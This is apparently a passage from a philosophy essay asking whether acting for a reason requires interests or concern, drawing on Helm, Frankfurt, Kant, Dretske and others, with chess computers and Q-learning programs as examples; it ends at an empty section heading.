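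Husserl's distinction explains why we can't discover a motive just by listing the objects around someone and their effects on her body. It also fits Othello, who acts on an infidelity he only imagines. But the distinction doesn't by itself imply that anything matters to the agent. A chess program may represent a piece as its opponent's queen without representing it as the piece with the chipped base. If the program attacks the queen, "it was trying to take the queen" may be true while "it was trying to take the chipped piece" is false. The substitution test therefore seems to detect that something represents its surroundings in a particular way, whether or not anything matters to it.

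How things appear to a person can also leave her unmoved. She may see that a chair would be good to sit on and feel no inclination to sit. Some phenomenologists conclude that motivation needs feeling as well as perception. Someone in a stuffy room, for example, feels that the situation calls for opening the window. The feeling has to be about that particular action, because a low mood can last a whole afternoon without inclining anyone to open the window. Such a feeling comes close to concern, but of an undemanding kind, since the person needn't judge that she ought to open the window or weigh doing so against anything else.

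### The argument from chess computers

In *The concept of a person* (2012, first published in the 1980s), Charles Taylor holds that a person must have his own point of view on things. In his view, things *matter* to agents, including animals. An animal's purposes are its own, whereas a machine has a purpose only relative to the people who build or use it. Taylor opposes the idea that people are distinguished mainly by their skill at representing the world and planning, which would mean that a machine that calculated well enough had everything essential to being a person.

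Taylor sets more conditions for being a person than for being an agent. Calhoun, in *Morality, Identity, and Historical Explanation*, quotes Taylor's view that a person in the full sense needs "a sense of yourself as agent" and must be able to make plans and hold values. A cat that retreats from a dog can have purposes and aversions without meeting these conditions. So Taylor's claim about mattering could support the interest requirement for cats as well as people.

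Helm, in *Emotions and Motivation*, turns the idea into an argument about desire. He had already drawn the central contrast in *The Significance of Emotions* (1994), where he separates the goal-directedness of a chess-playing computer from what he calls robust desire. Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. A chess computer has states that represent a goal, that the world must fit, and that lead it to choose suitable means.
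2. Those states are not desires.
3. They are not desires because winning doesn't matter to the computer.
4. So nothing has genuine desires unless things matter to it.
5. Acting intentionally, as opposed to merely pursuing a goal, means being moved by what matters to one.
6. So only something to which things matter can act intentionally.

Helm's word for mattering is "import". A goal has import for someone if she finds it worth pursuing. Vierkant, in a review of Helm's book *Emotional Reason*, gives Helm's example of a dog that wants to leave the house because it values the fresh air.

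A Humean could reply that the computer does have a desire, but only the desire to win at chess. Helm answers that the Humean picture lets us criticise a man's desire for a third helping of cake because it conflicts with his desire to lose weight, but gives us no way to ask whether either thing is worth wanting. Many Humeans would accept this consequence, since Hume himself thought that passions are not the kind of thing that reason can condemn.

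The claim that the computer lacks desires *because* winning doesn't matter to it is harder to defend. A chess computer lacks many other things too, such as representations of anything beyond the game and the ability to decide to do something else. O'Brien's conditions for intentional agency, such as being able to suppress a desire when the goal is out of reach, don't include concern but might still exclude the computer. To show that concern makes the difference, Helm would need to compare the computer with something that matched an animal in these other respects but to which nothing mattered. Vierkant complains that Helm ignores philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, who are realists about states like belief and desire and would be natural opponents here.

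### What caring adds to being moved

Helm answers the charge that "it matters to her" just means "it moves her". He says that having a clean house matters to someone only if he regularly notices when it gets dirty and is prepared to do something about it. This vigilance and readiness show up largely in emotions. Helm imagines being angry at his children for tracking in mud and feeling that they have done something offensive. He is angry at the children, but the anger makes sense only because a clean house matters to him, and he calls the clean house its "focus".

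One emotion commits him to others with the same focus. If he is angry about the mud, he ought also to worry about whether he can clean it up before his guests arrive, and to be relieved when he does. He ought to want to buy a doormat, or at least to talk to the children. On Helm's account, the clean house matters to him if it is the focus of a pattern of these emotions and desires, which are rationally connected and which he can be expected to continue. An occasional lapse doesn't destroy the pattern, but someone who never minded the dirt would not care about a clean house, even if he said he did.

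We can use this to find out whether the woman cares about the stranger's comfort. If she does, she will probably notice if he starts sweating again, be annoyed if somebody shuts the window, and be pleased when he puts his handkerchief away. Opening the window once shows that something moved her, but not that she would react in these ways.

Helm contrasts his account with those of Antonio Damasio and Jesse Prinz, who treat emotions as felt bodily responses that mark situations as good or bad. In Prinz's version, a positive or negative marker acts as a command like "More of this!" or "Less of this!" Helm objects that the marker only makes a response more or less likely, which is not the same as giving someone a reason for it. He also thinks Damasio ties emotion too closely to the body's smooth running, because what a person finds worthwhile needn't be anything biology can define. The octopus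 that starves while guarding her eggs suggests that motives can conflict with bodily well-being in other animals too.

In Helm's theory, emotions respond to what matters to someone, but what matters to her depends on her emotions. Helm accepts this circle and says that neither comes first. A wooden piece is a bishop only because of its role in a game with other pieces, and a state might likewise be a desire only because of its role in a pattern with other states. This is a reasonable account of desire, and it doesn't have to identify a first desire on which all the others depend.

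But on Helm's account, the pattern that makes up caring already includes desires, so caring can't be what turns a previously indifferent state into a desire. Like Bedau's reply about goals and goods, the account supports the claim that motives and concern occur together, but not the claim that concern explains motives.

Vierkant has a different worry, that on Helm's account whether an evaluation is correct depends only on the coherence of the pattern. A man's emotions, desires and judgements could fit together around something ridiculous. This is a problem if Helm wants to explain what is really worth pursuing, but it matters less for motives, because people do care about ridiculous things and act accordingly.

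The philosopher Harry Frankfurt uses "caring" for something more demanding than desire. In "The Importance of What We Care About" (1982), he says that a person who cares about something is invested in it, so he stands to lose if it suffers and to benefit if it thrives. In later work he adds that caring about something involves wanting to keep the desire for it. A man who wants an ice cream may be content for the desire to pass, but if he cares about his daughter's education, he would not be content to stop wanting her to do well.

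Frankfurt doesn't make caring, in his sense, a condition of having desires. In 1971 he used the word "wanton" for a creature that is moved by its desires but has no preference about which ones move it. He counted all nonhuman animals with desires as wantons, along with very young children. On his view, the dog scratching at the cupboard has a desire even though it doesn't care about chocolate in his sense. An argument for the interest requirement that combined Helm's premises with Frankfurt's meaning of "care" would wrongly deny motives to dogs.

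### Opening a window for a stranger

The woman at the window tests the specific version, which says that her motive for cooling the stranger draws on her own interest in his being cooler. In his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the bishop and philosopher Joseph Butler argued that a person can want something other than her own satisfaction. It is easy to think the woman must be acting for her own benefit, because every desire she has is hers, and so is the satisfaction if she gets what she wants. Butler called the desire for one's own happiness self-love, and distinguished it from particular passions, which aim at other things. Hunger, for example, aims at food, and compassion aims at relieving somebody's distress.

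Butler also thought that the pleasure of satisfying a desire usually depends on the desire. If the woman had been indifferent to the stranger, seeing him cool down would not have pleased her, so she can't have begun with a wish for that pleasure and taken an interest in him as a result. This is a good reply to the suggestion that she helped only for the pleasure of helping, but it isn't a general proof that people have unselfish motives. Some pleasures may not depend on a prior desire, as when a baby enjoys its first taste of sugar. The woman may also have opened the window to relieve her own discomfort at seeing him suffer.

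In 1981, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested an explanation of that kind. Volunteers watched a young woman, Elaine, apparently receiving electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Some had read that Elaine's values were much like their own, which was meant to make them more sympathetic. If they didn't take her place, some could leave after watching two trials, while others had to watch all ten. Among the volunteers who could leave early, 91% of those who thought Elaine was like them offered to swap, compared with 18% of those who thought she wasn't. If the sympathetic volunteers had only wanted to stop feeling upset, leaving would have been much easier. But each group had only 11 people, and the result doesn't exclude subtler selfish motives, such as avoiding guilt afterwards.

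If the woman wants the stranger to be comfortable for his own sake, the specific version is false if "interest" means a benefit to her, but it can still be true if "interest" means concern. Helm notes that things other than herself can have import for a person, so the stranger's comfort can matter to the woman even if she gains nothing by it.

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains a harder case for the specific version. Kant distinguishes taking an interest in something from acting *from* interest. Someone acts from interest, in his sense, when an inclination draws her to the outcome. The inclination needn't be selfish in the ordinary sense, so a woman who opens a window out of sympathy acts from interest. But Kant also imagines a man so overcome by his own grief that he no longer feels sympathy for others, who helps them anyway because it is his duty.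 Such a man could open the window for the stranger. Kant would say he takes an interest in the action and the principle behind it, not in its outcome.

A defender can say that the man's motive draws on his concern to do what is right, much as a thirsty woman's motive for putting a coin in a slot draws on her concern for a drink. That is plausible, but it weakens the specific version, because the man is no longer interested in the stranger's being cooler for its own sake. For Kant, taking an interest in an action is part of being moved by reason to do it, so he does not support the claim that interests turn causes into motives. He also says that only rational beings take an interest in anything, while other animals merely feel sensory impulses, so in his sense of the word the rat at the lever has no interests, even when it is hungry.

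### Whims, compulsions and ruinous desires

People also do things intentionally without seeming to care about the result. Piper, in *Moral Interiority*, gives the example of absently peeling the label off a bottle of ginger beer. Anxiety, habit or just the feel of the damp bottle may prompt the peeling, and the person may feel no disappointment or regret if something stops it. Piper concludes that the purpose of an action need not supply its motive. A driver stuck in traffic may honk out of frustration, without trying to achieve anything. She calls motives like frustration backward-looking, because they respond to a situation, and contrasts them with forward-looking ones such as desires and resolutions.

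By Helm's test, it doesn't matter to the person whether the label comes off. If she still has a motive to remove it, the specific version is false even when "interest" means concern. A defender could reply that the anxiety is not a motive in the relevant sense, because it doesn't move her *towards* having a bare bottle. But the defender would then have to admit that some intentional actions have no motive in that sense, so the requirement would explain less.

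She could also say that a whim does involve concern, but that the concern doesn't last long enough to show. Milligan's *Whimsical Desires* raises a parallel problem about action. If we describe the conditions broadly enough, we can always say that people with a desire are disposed to act on it, since they would bring about what they want if they could. In the same way, we can always say that someone would have cared if the whim had lasted. This protects the theory only by making it impossible for any whim to count against it.

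Compulsions raise the opposite difficulty, because the person may care strongly about *not* being moved by them. Suppose a woman has washed her hands five times, knows they are clean and wishes she could stop. If the sink is blocked, she finds another one, so her behaviour is not a spasm. On Frankfurt's account, she doesn't care about washing, because she doesn't want to have the desire. On Helm's account, her fear of dirt and her relief after washing suggest that clean hands matter to her, while her judgement suggests that more washing doesn't. He holds that when someone's judgement and emotions generally fail to agree, there may be no clear fact about what really matters to them. Yet she clearly has a motive to wash. If this can be clear when what matters to her is not, then having this particular motive doesn't seem to depend on its object mattering to her.

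An account based on concern can more easily explain desires that harm the person who has them. Butler remarked that when a man rushes into certain ruin to satisfy a present desire, nobody would call his motive self-love. Someone who spends his life savings on a lawsuit to humiliate a neighbour may know that the lawsuit will make his own life miserable. He is vigilant about every development in the case and furious at each delay, so by Helm's test the neighbour's defeat matters to him enormously. Like the dog's wish for chocolate, his motive is a counterexample to the claim that every motive aims at a benefit, but it is compatible with the claim that every motive involves concern.

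Helm allows, in a note, that someone can desire something that has no import for her. He calls such a desire defective in the same way as an emotion about something that doesn't matter to the person, as when someone who doesn't care about having a clean house gets angry about mud. But a defective desire is still a desire, and it can still move someone. His theory therefore supports the general version, understood as the claim that nothing can have desires unless some things matter to it, but it doesn't support the specific version as a rule without exceptions.

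Only the general version fits all these cases. The person peeling the label, the woman at the sink and the man in court all care about plenty of things, whatever we say about the motives in question. But this is weak evidence, because every example involves a human being, and people nearly always care about something. The positive case for the general version still rests on Helm's explanation of what the chess computer lacks.

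### Whether concern has to be felt

Helm calls emotions feelings of import, and in Vierkant's summary, fear differs from a calm judgement that something is dangerous because fear involves strong sensations. Sinhababu (2005), in *What desire is*, also makes feeling part of desire. On his account, a person desires something only if she will do what she believes will bring it about and her pleasure or displeasure changes with how likely it seems to her. A woman who opened windows for every sweating stranger she met would not, on this account, desire their comfort if neither success nor failure ever pleased or upset her.

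According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Galen Strawson thinks that a state can be *about* something only in a conscious being, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He also argues that there could be creatures that were unable to act but could be pleased or displeased by what happened, and that these creatures would have desires. If he is right, felt concern isn't enough for agency, since such creatures would care about things without being able to act.

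Others think that pleasure is an effect of getting what one wants. If so, wanting can't consist in pleasure. Some experiments support distinguishing pleasure from the processes that normally drive behaviour. The encyclopedia reports evidence that rats still enjoy tastes after losing the brain's dopamine-based reward system, which some researchers regard as a common cause of action, pleasure and learning. This shows that the reward system isn't needed for this kind of pleasure, but not that a creature that had never felt anything could want something.

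Ordinary motives often involve no noticeable feeling. A woman deep in conversation may get up to open a window for someone and recall no emotion about it afterward. She may still have been disposed to feel, say, irritation if the window had stuck, and Sinhababu's account requires only that disposition. Kant's grieving man is a stronger case, because other people's comfort no longer affects his feelings at all. If he acts for a reason, as he seems to, then a motive doesn't require felt concern for the outcome it aims at.

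A further question is whether an agent must be able to feel anything at all. Strawson's premise about thought in general would settle this. But it would rule out beliefs as well as desires in anything without consciousness, so it doesn't show that interests have a special role in motivation. Helm comes closer to showing this, because he connects what matters to someone with what she attends to and is prepared to act on. But much of the pattern he describes, such as keeping watch over something, responding to threats and changing plans when they fail, can be explained without mentioning experience. His reasons for thinking that caring involves attention and action don't by themselves show that it has to be felt.

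## How a reason can cause behaviour

When the woman opens the window for the stranger, nerve signals make her muscles contract and her arm pushes the frame. A physiologist could in principle explain the whole movement without mentioning the stranger. If Davidson is right, her reason is also a cause, but it isn't obvious what it adds to the physical explanation. Her belief that the stranger is hot is presumably a brain state that affects her muscles through its electrical and chemical properties. That the belief is *about* the stranger seems to make no difference to her muscles.

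In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske tried to show that a state's content makes a difference to what the state causes. As Jaegwon Kim explains in *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010), Dretske began with Davidson's thesis that reasons rationalise behaviour by causing it, and then needed to show how content could make this difference. His answer appeals to what an internal state means and how it came to control movement, so it rivals the view that interests turn causes into motives.

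### Triggering and structuring causes

An arm can rise without its owner raising it, for instance if someone else lifts it. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, presents this difference as the starting point of Dretske's theory. A physiologist explains why a woman's arm rose, but the question of why she *raised* it is about a process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M. On Dretske's view, her reasons help to explain why C causes M.

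One can explain such a process in two ways. When the living room cools to 19°C, the thermostat turns on the heating. The drop in temperature is the *triggering cause*, because it explains why the heating comes on now. The *structuring cause* is an electrician's earlier work connecting the thermostat to the boiler, which explains why the thermostat turns on the heating and not the washing machine. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are its structuring causes.

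This seems to allow both the physiologist and the woman to be right. Biological events trigger her behaviour, and facts about what her internal states represent help explain why those events have the effects they do.

### A thermostat, a plant and a bird

Dretske's account of representation starts from a simpler relation, which he calls indication. A state indicates that the room is cold only if, given certain background conditions, the room is certain to be cold whenever the state occurs. Because a state can't indicate something false, indication alone can't account for mistaken beliefs. Dretske therefore says that a state *represents* the cold when it has the function of indicating it. The state acquires this function when some process recruits it to cause an output because of what it indicates. It can then fail to perform its function, and so represent the room as cold when it isn't.

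Engineers put a temperature-sensitive strip in a thermostat's switch because it bends as the room cools. What the strip indicates therefore influenced the wiring, but only through what the engineers believed and wanted. If they had wrongly believed that a different strip bent in the cold, they would have used that one. In a 1985 paper quoted by Beckermann, Dretske says that machines can respond to meaningful signs, but that the signs' meaning doesn't explain what the machines do.

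Dretske's example in "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999) is a plant, which has no engineer. The flowers of the scarlet gilia change colour at the height of summer. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that the plant must have some internal state that is correlated with the season and causes the change. Hummingbirds visit the red flowers early in the summer, and moths visit the paler ones after the hummingbirds have left. Botanists say that the plant changes colour in order to attract pollinators. In a passage quoted by Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, Dretske rejects this description because the plants would change colour whether or not this attracted any pollinators.

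He also relies on a distinction between explaining a population and explaining an individual. If a choir admits only people who can read music, the auditions explain why everyone in the choir can read music, but not why Maria can, since she learned from her aunt. In the same way, selection may explain why there are gilias that change colour in summer, but a particular gilia does so because of the genes it inherited.

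The explanation does concern the individual in Butlin's example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird pecks at various things as it explores and finds that the red pellets taste good. Its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, and the reward strengthens the connection between that state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have been especially rewarding, and the connection would not have formed. So the fact that the state indicates red pellets helps to explain why this particular bird now pecks when it sees them. Dretske concludes that thought governs the bird's behaviour, which is what he requires for action.

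In 1985 he classed a dog that sniffs out marijuana with the machines, arguing that it can smell the drug but lacks the concepts needed to believe the drug is there. On his later account, however, a dog's training seems to give its internal states much the same history as the bird's.

Dennett asked why learning should matter so much when evolution or a designer can also connect an indicator to an output. One reply is that if learning weren't required, thermostats and plants would count as agents. Butlin rightly finds this unsatisfying, since Dennett could ask what is wrong with that result. Butlin's better suggestion is that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into its original form. The contrast between populations and individuals is also open to dispute. Karen Neander has argued that selection can help explain an individual's traits, because earlier rounds of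 selection affect which new variations are likely to arise. If she is right, the gilia and the bird differ less than Dretske thought.

But if Dretske is right about the gilia, a cause of behaviour doesn't become a motive just because the behaviour is beneficial. Changing colour is good for the plant, at least if reproducing is part of a plant's good, and this benefit helps explain how such plants evolved. Dretske still denies that the plant has a purpose, because it hasn't learned to change colour, not because it has no stake in doing so.

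### Whether a reward is an interest

The bird learned only because eating the pellets rewarded it, so the theory needs an account of reward. Ludwig reports that Dretske uses reward to explain desire. Suppose a movement brings about a result, R, when an indicator is present, and this strengthens the link between the indicator and the movement. Dretske identifies the tendency for such links to form with a "pure desire" for R. A bird with a pure desire for water is one in which getting water strengthens whatever behaviour led to it.

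If acting for a reason requires learning, learning requires reward, and a reward is something good for the learner, then only things with interests can act for reasons. The last premise is doubtful. Rats will learn to press a lever for saccharin, which tastes sweet but gives them no energy. By Dretske's definition they want it, although it does them no good.

Pleasure is a more promising candidate, since saccharin presumably tastes nice to a rat. But Dretske's definition includes only the strengthening of a connection. A defender of the interest requirement would have to show that only a pleasant experience could strengthen the connection, which is hard to believe because engineers build machines that learn from rewards.

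She could appeal to evolution instead. Animals find sweet things rewarding because sweet foods usually helped their ancestors to survive, so perhaps a reward stands in for an interest in surviving. William James would have objected. In an 1890 passage that Bauer quotes, he complains that people who talk about evolution treat survival as if it were an end in itself for the body. In his view, a body's organs are indifferent to whether it survives, and a reaction is useful or harmful only in the judgement of some "commenting intelligence", which may be the animal's own. If he is right, the link with survival makes a reward matter to the animal only if the animal already has some attitude to surviving or to the reward. But Dretske's theory was meant to explain such attitudes.

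A machine shows how little a reward needs to be. Butlin describes Q-learning, a method by which a program learns to play video games using changes in the score as rewards. The program estimates the value, *Q*, of taking each action in each situation. After each action it adjusts its estimate in the direction of the error,

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of the action just taken, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The number *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

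Suppose a program has to open a door, which earns nothing, and then pick up a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the game. All its estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and each adjustment is half the error. In the first game, its estimate for picking up the coin rises to 5, while its estimate for opening the door stays at zero. In the second game, the error for opening the door is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. The program is beginning to favour opening the door because doing so leads to the coin.

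The 10 points affect the program only by changing these estimates. If a programmer replaced 10 with −10, the same procedure would teach the program to avoid the coin. If that change gave the program an interest in avoiding the coin, anyone could give a program interests, or reverse them, by typing a number, and the interest requirement would exclude very little. It seems better to call a reward in this sense a selection mechanism, which strengthens some connections and weakens others, as natural selection spreads some traits and removes others.

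Butlin nevertheless argues that such a program is an agent with a goal. He thinks Dretske's conditions are too weak, because an image classifier called AlexNet meets them. During training, AlexNet learned to label pictures correctly by comparing its answers with the right ones. Its internal states that indicate pandas came to produce the label "panda" because they indicate pandas. But AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture it gets next. Butlin requires an agent to have learned to produce outputs because they contribute to later rewards. This gives the whole system a standard by which it can do well or badly. He adds that his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so a defender can accept it and still deny that the program has a motive.

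Her best case is one in which the learner's own good is part of the structuring cause. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food will usually avoid that food afterwards, and the fact that eating it was bad for the rat helps to explain why. Even here, the harm seems to work through a signal such as nausea. A drug that caused the same nausea without doing any harm would presumably put the rat off the food just as well. If nausea itself is bad for the rat, as it is on a sentience account, an interest is part of the structuring cause. Dretske's theory permits this, but it doesn't require every reward or punishment to be good or bad in itself for the learner.

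A theory must also distinguish what rewarded an agent from what the agent wants. The woman at the window may have become considerate because people smiled at her when she was kind as a child, but it doesn't follow that she opens windows to get smiles. Dretske's definition of a pure desire makes this distinction hard to draw, because the pure desire would be for whatever rewarded her. He also needs to explain how other desires develop from pure ones, or his theory would make a history of reward look like a hidden selfish motive.

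### A duplicate with no history

Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical replica of him, known as Swampman, who behaves just as Davidson would. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Dretske among the philosophers whose theories face an objection from this case, because they make what a state means depend on its history. Swampman has the same nerves and muscles as Davidson and laughs when someone tickles him, but he has learned nothing, so Dretske's theory implies that he has no beliefs and does nothing for a reason.

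Ludwig asks us to suppose that a person, perhaps oneself, came into existence five minutes ago. We would still explain what he did by citing his reasons. Ludwig takes this to show that when people ask why someone did something, they are not asking how he learned to do it. He considers the objection that the example begs the question by assuming that a person without a history could have thoughts. He answers that we can easily make sense of the example, and that this is some evidence against the theory.

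Butlin accepts the surprising result that a perfect replica of an adult would not immediately be an agent, although on his view a system gradually becomes one as learning comes to explain more of what it does. He also denies that a program trained without reward to copy the outputs of a Q-learning program would be an agent, however well it played.

This consequence is hard to accept. If a replica of the woman opened the window and remarked that the man looked hot, it would be very odd to insist that she had no reason for opening it. A defender of Dretske can say that we credit her with a reason because we are used to inferring a normal history from normal behaviour. But we are still inclined to do so when we know that she has no history.

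The replica case also helps test whether interests matter. She presumably feels pain and hunger from the start, and if so she has interests on a sentience account. If Dretske is right that she has no reasons, then her interests, even together with an ordinary human brain, aren't enough to turn the causes of her movements into motives. If he is wrong, she doesn't need a history to have reasons, and her reasons must depend on what she is like now. That could include her interests, but it also includes how her brain represents the room and controls her arm.

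### The brick from Hoboken

A belief may move us only through its physical properties, in which case the fact that it is about a stranger would not help explain what we do. *It Is What You Think* (Lalor 1997) expresses this worry by quoting Dretske's comparison with a brick thrown through a window. The brick came from Hoboken, New Jersey, but its origin is irrelevant to why the glass broke. Similarly, a shop accepts a banknote because of how it looks, so a good counterfeit works just as well even though it lacks the right history.

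Dretske conceded in 1990 that meaning doesn't explain an individual event of this kind, because an event with the same physical properties but no meaning would have had the same effect in similar circumstances. He held that meaning can still explain a pattern, because it helps to explain why events of one type cause events of another. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a widespread complaint that Dretske answered the wrong question. People wanted to know how the content of the woman's belief contributed to this movement of her arm, but he explained why states of that type cause movements of that type. The same article proposes extending his view of behaviour to mental states, so that their content can matter on each occasion.

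Ludwig argues that Dretske has not explained even the pattern. A belief rarely has one characteristic effect. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you may do nothing, insult him in return or plan his downfall, depending on your temper and your other beliefs and desires. A history in which a state came to cause one movement can't explain why it now causes a different one. Dretske could say that learning recruits the state for a flexible role, in which its effects depend on other states. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement doesn't explain how a state could acquire such a role. This objection is serious because acting for a reason often involves doing something new. The woman, for example, may never have opened this kind of window or helped this kind of stranger before.

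Another objection is that, on Dretske's account, the bird's visual state represents red pellets only after learning has recruited it to cause pecking, so the fact that it represents them can't explain why it was recruited. It was recruited because it already *indicated* red pellets. Dretske could avoid the problem by treating indication as enough for representation, but then almost everything would represent something, since almost everything has indicated something in the past.

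In reply to an early version of Ludwig's paper, Dretske suggested that citing a belief points us to the earlier fact that caused the behaviour. Ludwig wonders why we don't cite that fact directly. One practical reason is that we seldom know what someone's brain states indicated years ago, but we often know what she believes now. Even so, on Dretske's suggestion the belief's content is only a sign of a cause.

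Lalor describes another defence of content, by Colin Allen. Allen argues that a counterfeit note works only because most notes are genuine. If the police stopped catching forgers, people might no longer accept any notes. Similarly, a brain state that lacks its usual content might still have its usual effects, but only because most such states do have that content. Lalor thinks Allen concedes too much, because behaviour includes more than bodily movement. A woman fleeing from a rhinoceros and a woman sprinting in the Olympics may move their legs in the same way, but they are doing different things.

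Ludwig thinks we don't have to choose between content and physiology when explaining behaviour. A computer rests on a desk because the desk is solid, and also because of the forces between the particles in the two surfaces. These explanations are compatible because the desk's microscopic structure explains its solidity. Reasons might depend on the brain in a similar way, although Ludwig admits that philosophers still have to work out how.

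A version of the same worry applies to interests, since a benefit may play no part in causing the behaviour of whatever receives it, as with the dog's vaccination. Dretske's distinction partly helps defenders of the interest requirement, because an interest could be a structuring cause of behaviour even when all the triggering causes are chemical. It doesn't help with the gilia, where a benefit seems to have structured the behaviour without producing a motive.

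### The climber who loses his grip

Davidson's own example of a desire that produces the right movement in the wrong way is a climber holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his hands slacken and the other man falls. His desire and belief would rationalise letting go, and they cause him to let go, but he doesn't do it intentionally.

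Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such chains as the most serious problem for the causal theory that grew out of Davidson's account. Requiring the agent to have interests doesn't solve the problem, because the climber's life may depend on losing the extra weight, and he may care about that intensely, whether he lets go on purpose or loses his grip from horror.

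Dretske's distinction suggests a partial solution. Fear makes people's hands shake, but this climber never acquired that connection by learning that shaking gets rid of unwanted weight. The meaning of his belief therefore doesn't explain why it makes his hands slacken. But a climber who drops his companion deliberately has presumably never practised doing so either, so the solution works only if Dretske can explain new behaviour.

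Another suggestion is that an intentional movement must be sensitive to the details of the plan. A climber who meant to let go of the rope would have untied it if it had been tied to his belt, whereas trembling hands would have trembled anyway. Christopher Peacocke objected with the case of a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions and stimulates her nerves so that her movements match her plan in every detail. Peacocke thought the movements were still not her actions because they didn't originate with her, though someone could reply that the neurophysiologist only relays her intentions to her muscles, as a nerve would, in a more complicated way.

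### Frankfurt's spider

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it while it takes place. He thought causal theories were wrong to distinguish actions from mere movements by what happened beforehand. The climber isn't guiding his hands as they slacken, whatever caused them to slacken.

Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. Gravity alone moves the car, and the driver is content with its speed and direction, so he does nothing. He is still guiding the car, because he can steer or brake if it starts to go wrong.

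Frankfurt thought that the contrast between acting and merely moving isn't unique to people. A spider that walks along the ground is doing something. If a boy ties strings to its legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the legs move but the spider isn't walking. Frankfurt took this to be the same contrast as that between a person who raises her arm and one whose arm someone else lifts. If spiders have no intentions or reasons, the contrast can't consist in having them. *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* raises the question of whether we can be sure that spiders have no intentions. Some jumping spiders do take long detours to reach their prey. But the argument would still work if some simpler creature could move itself without having intentions.

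Later writers disagree about Frankfurt's proposal. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) argues that philosophers should stop trying to defend causal theories against deviant causal chains and build on the idea that control identifies agency. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems in existing versions of the theory and recommends going back to Anscombe.

The thermostat corrects errors without having interests, so guidance doesn't require interests merely because it involves keeping something from going wrong. It may seem to require them because the driver has his own reasons for wanting to stay on the road. Correction also isn't enough to make guidance the agent's own. Frankfurt points out that when a person's pupils widen as the light fades, she isn't the one guiding the change. The same is true of the sleeper's breathing. An account of guidance by the agent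 therefore has to explain what more is needed.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the movements of the spider's legs have an aim "for the spider". This could mean that getting across the table matters to the spider, or only that the aim belongs to the spider as a whole, and not to one of its legs or to the boy with the strings. Frankfurt's contrast needs only the weaker meaning. The spider is walking only when it controls its own legs, and we can tell whether the spider or the boy controls them without knowing whether the spider is better off on the other side.

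McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, tries to explain how a movement caused by a part can belong to the whole. When a quarterback throws a pass and a receiver carries the ball into the end zone, the team scores, because the players' roles serve the team's ends. McAdam thinks desire has a similar role in an animal. Its function is to track what is good for the animal and make the animal pursue it, so a movement caused by desire counts as the animal's own.

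If this is right, an animal's guidance of its movements depends on its having a good. But McAdam applies the same account to robots, whose parts serve ends that their designers gave them. So his account generally requires the whole to have ends, but not a good of its own. It also leaves a question about people, because the woman's desire to cool the stranger does not obviously track her own good, yet she guides her arm just as surely when she opens the window for him as when she opens it for herself.

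## Telling choice apart from sensitivity to circumstances

Spiders of the genus *Portia* will detour around an obstacle to reach their prey, even when this puts the prey out of sight. Okasha reports that experiments suggest the spider turns at each moment according to whether there are horizontal lines in its field of vision, and that these turns add up to the most direct path. This process is simpler than choosing a route, even though the spiders seem to study the ground and pick one before setting off.

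Choosing here means doing something because of what it will bring about. The spider's detour is plastic and varies with the terrain, but neither feature shows that the spider compared routes. Natural selection produces behaviour that fits the circumstances in which it evolved, whatever goes on inside the animal. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) point out in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that, in those circumstances, behaviour that involves no beliefs or desires will look just as rational as behaviour that does. Researchers therefore have to test the animal where its usual behaviour no longer works.

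Merely watching an animal also leaves too many explanations open. A man who walks into the rain without an umbrella may think it is dry outside, or he may like getting wet. Bennett argues in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991) that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. He adds in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990) that a single episode can't be interpreted, so researchers need to see how the animal behaves across a class of situations.

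### Two criteria for goal-directed action

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's act calls for explanation by belief and desire only if experiments show that it meets two criteria:

1. The act depends on knowledge of what it brings about. If it stops producing the outcome, or begins to prevent it, the animal should change what it does.
2. The act depends on the present value of the outcome. If the animal stops wanting the outcome, it should stop performing the act, even before it has had a chance to find out that the act now leads to something unwanted.

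Heyes and Dickinson wanted criteria for explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires that some behaviour would fail. They argue that such explanations, like saying that a sunflower wants the sun, mean little until someone says when they are unacceptable. They don't claim that one experiment can settle the matter. If an animal's behaviour doesn't change, perhaps no belief or desire was controlling it, or perhaps the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

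The criteria are tests for a motive, and using them to define what it is to have one is a further step. Allen (1995), in *Intentionality*, warns against taking such steps too early. Before anyone understood atomic structure, people identified gold by its colour, density and hardness. Those properties were useful for sorting samples, but defining gold by them would have been a mistake, since gold might have turned out to come in more than one form.

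### Chicks that chased their food away

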